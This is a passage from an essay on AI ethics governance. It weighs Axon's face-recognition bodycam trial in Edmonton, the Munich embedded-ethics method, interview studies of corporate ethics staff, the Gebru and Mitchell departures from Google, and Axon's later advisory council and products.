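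In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) defends the trial as research, not a product launch. He writes that Axon stopped in 2019 because the technology was not ready, and that it has since become much more accurate. The company tunes the system to avoid false matches, even if it misses some people on the list, and a human checks every match. He adds that Axon drew on the advisory council that replaced the old board.

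Friedman told the Associated Press that a pilot was "a great idea" but that this one lacked transparency and accountability. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations, and he thought neither a police force nor its supplier should make such a decision.

The board's 2019 conditions give a way to judge between them. Smith may be right about overall accuracy, but his post gives no error rates. On equal performance, Axon conceded that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, reviewed the project in September 2025 and raised no objection, but that review fell well short of the open public process the board wanted. Axon had agreed only to wait until the technology improved, so restarting did not in itself break its word. But the board that set the conditions no longer existed by then, and Axon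 decided for itself that it was time to go ahead.

A fault stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked to extend the trial into January, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The article also names the algorithm's supplier, the Israeli company Corsight AI, which Axon had declined to identify. In April 2026 the police still had to report on the trial before taking any further step. An undated page on the Edmonton Police Service website, still online in August 2026, says the cameras have no built-in face recognition. The page may predate the trial, but nothing suggests that the technology has gone into regular use there.

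### Law as the backstop

Two people who worked on the ION review concluded that boards like theirs are not enough. Ryan Calo, a law professor and former board member, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop", because a society decides through law what to forbid. Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project, found it "very problematic" to rely on companies to set up boards that deal with the harms of their own products.

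The Taser drone case supports them, because nothing in the dispute obliged Axon to stop. The company paused because of criticism and can resume whenever it expects less criticism. The board had reached a similar view of its own limits, since it wanted legislators to authorise any use of ION and had called for regulation of licence plate readers.

Edmonton is a harder case because Alberta did have a law requiring the police to submit a privacy assessment to the province's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod. According to reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*, her office received the assessment on the afternoon of 2 December, the day the police presented the trial to the public, and warned that the trial might be over before the office finished its review. McLeod said the police needed to hear from her before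 they started. The police replied that the regulation required only "submission", Biometric Update reported. She was still reviewing the project in mid-April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026).

Like Axon's board in June 2022, McLeod learned of the plan at the last moment and could not stop it in time. A law that only requires consultation can fail in the same way as a company's promise to consult. To be the backstop Calo wants, a law would have to prohibit the use or require someone's approval before the first camera is switched on.

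Even a strict law applies only within its own territory. The European Union bans police from scanning faces in public in real time, except for serious crimes, while police in Britain use the technology on London's streets. Smith writes that Axon deliberately began its tests in places outside the United States where police use of face recognition was already growing. Unlike a law, Axon's 2019 decision covered its body cameras everywhere, including places where no legislature had considered face recognition.

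## Placing ethicists inside the development team

Axon's board depended on the company to tell it about new products, whereas an ethicist in the development team hears about decisions while the engineers are still discussing them. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich had tried this arrangement in seven health projects by 2024, and theirs is the best-documented version.

### The Munich method

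In *Embedded ethics*, McLennan, the medical ethicist Alena Buyx and their colleagues argue that published principles give developers too little guidance. A programmer who reads that medical AI should be "just" still does not know which patients the training data should include. Few developers have studied ethics systematically, and few trained ethicists work in technology companies. They propose that developers and ethicists work on these problems together, from the first planning meeting until the product is in use.

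The ethicists and developers begin with a protocol that sets how often they meet, where, and who attends. They also agree on who makes decisions. One option is to follow hospitals, where ethicists advise and the doctor remains responsible. The lead developer would then make the final decision. The team can also share decisions more evenly. Either way, McLennan and colleagues want a procedure for handling disagreements between ethicists and developers, though they leave its design to each team.

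When a problem comes up, the ethicist states which ethical framework she is using and why it suits the project. Suppose a program ranks patients for a scarce treatment. An ethicist who wants the greatest total benefit may favour younger patients, while one who thinks every patient has an equal claim may object to using age at all. If the ethicist explains her framework, the engineers can challenge it and don't have to take her advice on authority. She will often offer them several defensible options.

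The meetings must take place even when nobody has noticed a problem, because developers who consult an ethicist only about the ethical issues they notice will miss the rest.

### What the ethicist does all day

The 2024 toolbox *Embedded Ethics in Practice* describes nine methods. Early in a project, the ethicist works out who has a stake in it and reviews what others have written about similar technology. She then observes her colleagues at work and interviews them about their habits and assumptions. She brings in outsiders, such as patients and nurses, through focus groups and interviews. She also checks the data for bias, runs workshops where the team discusses her findings, and publishes the results with the engineers.

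Some of these methods revealed things the engineers had missed. In a project on robots for older people, nursing students suggested uses that the developers had not thought of. A bias check on software that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays found a larger performance gap between men and women among old patients than among young ones. The software performed worst for old women, and separate checks for sex and age would have understated the problem.

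Other results concerned what happens after the research. In a neurotechnology project, an ethicist observed researchers and patients, which raised the question of who maintains a brain implant once a trial ends. The project's ethics researchers concluded that trials need exit plans and identified who should help write them. In a dermatology project, a workshop led the team to publish a model card, a standard summary of what a model is for and how well it works for different groups.

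These results are useful, but most are findings, plans or documents. The clearest design change came from a project called METHAD.

### METHAD: from a missing variable to a new field

METHAD was a program to help with common moral dilemmas in hospitals. Two software engineers, an ethicist and a doctor chose its moral framework, identified the variables that mattered, and trained a model on clinical cases.

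The ethical issue was which factors the program could not take into account. If developers overlook a factor, they leave it out of both the data and the form doctors use to describe a patient. A doctor may know that the factor is decisive but have nowhere to enter it. The resulting error is called omitted-variable bias. The Munich researchers guard against it by listing every factor that might matter, because it is easier to delete a useless variable later than to discover that an important one is missing.

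The program had to account for quality of life as well as life expectancy. If it counted only months, it would favour an operation that gave a patient eight more months, even if the patient would spend nearly all of them in intensive care. The team therefore added estimates of quality of life after treatment to the data and the relevant categories to the user interface.

METHAD was an easy case for embedding, however. Its purpose was to give ethical advice, so the engineers had good reason to listen to an ethicist, and adding a variable did not threaten anyone's revenue. We can learn little from it about what happens when an ethicist's advice would delay a launch.

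### Choices to make before the ethicist starts

McLennan and colleagues consider having an ethicist as a dedicated team member the gold standard. Their example is Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who spent years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, where she attended laboratory meetings, helped draft research protocols and co-wrote papers. If a project can't afford this, an ethicist based elsewhere can regularly join its development meetings, in person or online.

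The toolbox recommends at least one full-time post for the whole project, and advises poorer projects to embed someone for selected phases only. That compromise can defeat the purpose, because an ethicist who joins for the testing phase arrives after the team has chosen its goal and its data. A company that can pay for only one phase should probably choose planning, even though some problems will appear only later.

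McLennan and colleagues leave open who should pay for embedded ethicists. They suggest public money for pilot programmes in universities, and hope that companies will pay once they see that ethicists can prevent expensive scandals. In a company, who appraises the ethicist may matter more. A research or ethics department could employ her and lend her to the team, so that the product manager doesn't appraise her. The department could ask the team for its opinion of her work without letting the team set her pay.

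When the team overrules the ethicist, the procedure for disagreements could, for example, send any dispute still open after a week to a named executive whose bonus does not depend on the launch and who must answer in writing. Without a deadline, the team can win most arguments by continuing to build.

Publication is the hardest of these choices to settle later. Developers will speak less freely if they expect their words to appear in a journal. McLennan and colleagues still want a public account, within the limits of confidentiality, of the main issues, the reasoning behind each decision, the disagreements and whatever remains unresolved. A company has little reason to publish the disagreements voluntarily, so the ethicist should have the right to publish them written into her contract before she starts.

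Finally, the team has to know what the ethicist's job is. The Munich researchers found that technical colleagues often wanted them to act as an outside ethics board and judge whether the research was ethical. They were willing to give some advice of this kind but saw their main task as analyzing the technology's effects more deeply. A written project plan can prevent this misunderstanding.

### Does the ethicist become a translator?

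One worry is that an embedded ethicist will take on the team's goals and, more specifically, become its translator. She would turn principles into technical requirements and explain the team's decisions in language that hospitals and regulators like.

The method does make this more likely. McLennan and colleagues want ethicists to help developers communicate with doctors and patients and go through regulatory approval. They also reject any attempt to govern development, because they think it would stop developers from talking openly. An ethicist who helped choose METHAD's variables had presumably already accepted that a program should advise on moral dilemmas.

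The proponents answer that translation is only part of the job. Their list of ethical questions starts with what a device is for and who will benefit from it. They insist that ethicists should not assume technology is the best solution, and that ethical work should stay separate from efforts to make a product more acceptable or easier to sell. They concede that companies may ignore ethical advice that costs them money, and that regulation or certification will sometimes have to back up that advice.

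This answers the charge that the method aims at translation, but an ethicist can still drift into translating. She is more likely to keep questioning a product's purpose if the team doesn't control her pay and she has somewhere to appeal. None of the Munich examples above ended with a team giving up its product, so they can't show how well the method works when an objection is that serious.

### What ethics staff in companies report

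Most studies of ethics staff in companies are about central teams. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Some belonged to responsible AI teams and others to teams for user safety or civic integrity. Four worked in machine learning without an ethics role and described ethics work from the outside.

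The ethics workers had little authority, and product teams often consulted them close to launch, when changes are expensive. Companies rewarded measurable results, and prevented harms are hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also separated ethics workers from the colleagues they had learned to work with. Those who raised a problem therefore bore much of the risk themselves, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

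The researchers had told participants they were interested in barriers and challenges, which may have attracted people with bad experiences. But *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) reports a similar lack of authority from interviews with 26 AI ethics professionals in the United States. All of them did work meant to affect products, and the study excluded pure researchers and legal and policy teams. Contractors and volunteers played a large part in this work, and they presumably had even less power than permanent staff.

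These professionals could not order changes, so they had to persuade product teams by arguing that regulation was coming or that an ethical flaw was also a quality defect. The quality argument works well for a speech recogniser that fails on some accents, because fixing it makes a better product, but badly for a program that accurately predicts which employees will join a union, because its accuracy is the problem. The study's title refers to the narrow kind of ethics that remains when staff can only use such arguments.

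Embedding ethicists in the development team should help get them consulted earlier, but it probably won't give them more authority. A reorganisation can also break up an embedded ethicist's team as easily as a central ethics team.

Workshops are a lighter way to reach developers. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) draws design principles from 70 "moral imagination" workshops and describes how such sessions fail. Epistemic trust is, roughly, trust in someone as a source of knowledge, and advisers who can't give orders need a lot of it. All seven researchers worked for Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, during at least part of the research, and three still own stock in the parent company, so they know the setting well but have an interest in how it is portrayed.

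### Two departures from Google

The best-known case of ethics staff facing consequences for dissent involves Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team. The team was a research group, so neither was an embedded ethicist.

In late 2020 Gebru and several co-authors, some of them at universities, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices in their training text, and the chance that readers will mistake fluent text for understanding. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had reviewed it and said that if Google did not meet her conditions for staying, she would agree on a date to leave. In December Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says that Google fired her.

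Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper left out relevant recent work and had been submitted too late for a proper internal review. Managers also objected to an email Gebru had sent colleagues criticising the company's diversity efforts. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

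Google's complaint about the deadline may have been fair, and a company can reasonably protect its employees' data. But the paper criticised a technology central to Google's business, and Google was the subject of the criticism and also decided whether the paper could be published. McLennan and colleagues cite Gebru's departure as an example of the extreme differences in power that ethicists face.

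The paper came out in March 2021 anyway, partly because some of its authors did not work for Google. An ethicist on a product team would rarely have coauthors outside the company.

### What Axon built after its board

Axon continued to seek outside advice on ethics after most of its ethics board resigned in June 2022. In September it set up an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of community leaders, academics and advocates of restorative justice. In October it added a British council to advise its research office there (Axon, 2022).

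Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup reported in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led it. The old board had relied on an outside organisation, the Policing Project, for its staff work, whereas the new council's manager is an Axon employee. She is Regina Holloway, a lawyer who used to work at the Policing Project and now leads Axon's Community Impact team, according to Axon's undated *Meet the team* page.

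The council also evaluates only "a limited number of early stage products per year", according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. If Axon's staff choose which products the council sees, they can withhold a contentious one without breaking any promise.

In 2024 Axon moved the council closer to embedding. According to Axon (2025), it assigned members to particular products based on their expertise, and they joined the product teams early in development. They remained outsiders, so the arrangement combines features of an outside board and embedded ethicists. If it works as described, members can learn far more about a product than they would from a presentation. Axon (2025) does not explain how often members meet the team or what happens when the team rejects their advice.

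Axon also has its own ethics staff, including a director of responsible AI. Another employee leads work on "product equity" across the product teams, and a third runs ethics training for the people who design and build the products. Council members have taught some of the sessions, on subjects such as bias in AI. These employees resemble a central ethics team more than embedded ethicists, and their job descriptions in *Meet the team* include no power to stop a product.

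The same year, Axon published its Responsible Innovation Framework. Axon's *2025 Responsibility Report* (2025) lists its commitments, several of which resemble the old board's demands. Axon promises that its robots will never decide by themselves to use force, and that it will monitor events through alerts rather than continuous surveillance. The old board had also wanted legislators to authorise any use of the Taser drone, but the listed commitments include nothing similar.

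The best public test of the council's influence is Draft One, software that drafts police reports from body camera audio. Axon says the council and police partners helped shape the product and the policies for using it. The name indicates to officers that the text is only a start, and the default settings limit its use for serious incidents such as felonies and arrests. Axon also commissioned or carried out a study of racial bias and a blind comparison of report quality.

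EFF judged Draft One much more harshly in July 2025, after examining police records and Axon's manuals. It found it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report the AI had written, and concluded that Draft One seemed deliberately designed to avoid audits. Both accounts could be true, since the council may have persuaded Axon on default settings but not on record-keeping, or may never have discussed records.

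Axon has become more open about its council since 2023. That year, The Markup found neither reports by the council nor its operating principles on Axon's website, and Axon would not make members available for interviews. The old board's recommendations had also disappeared from the site. Axon has since published yearly reports, beginning with one for 2023. The 2024 report also covers the work of Axon's Community Impact team, which manages the council.

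The company still gives the council credit without revealing its advice. When Smith cited the council in defence of the Edmonton trial, he did not say whether its members had supported the trial. On 24 October, Axon (2026) announced its Body 5 camera and Guardian, a set of AI features for cameras. While a camera is recording, Guardian can detect a possible conflict and send an alert, and a person then watches the live video and decides whether the officer needs help. This fits the promise to monitor through alerts, but it also brings live viewing, which the old board had strong views about, into more police encounters. The announcement describes the council as a key part of responsible innovation at Axon, but does not mention whether the council reviewed Guardian.
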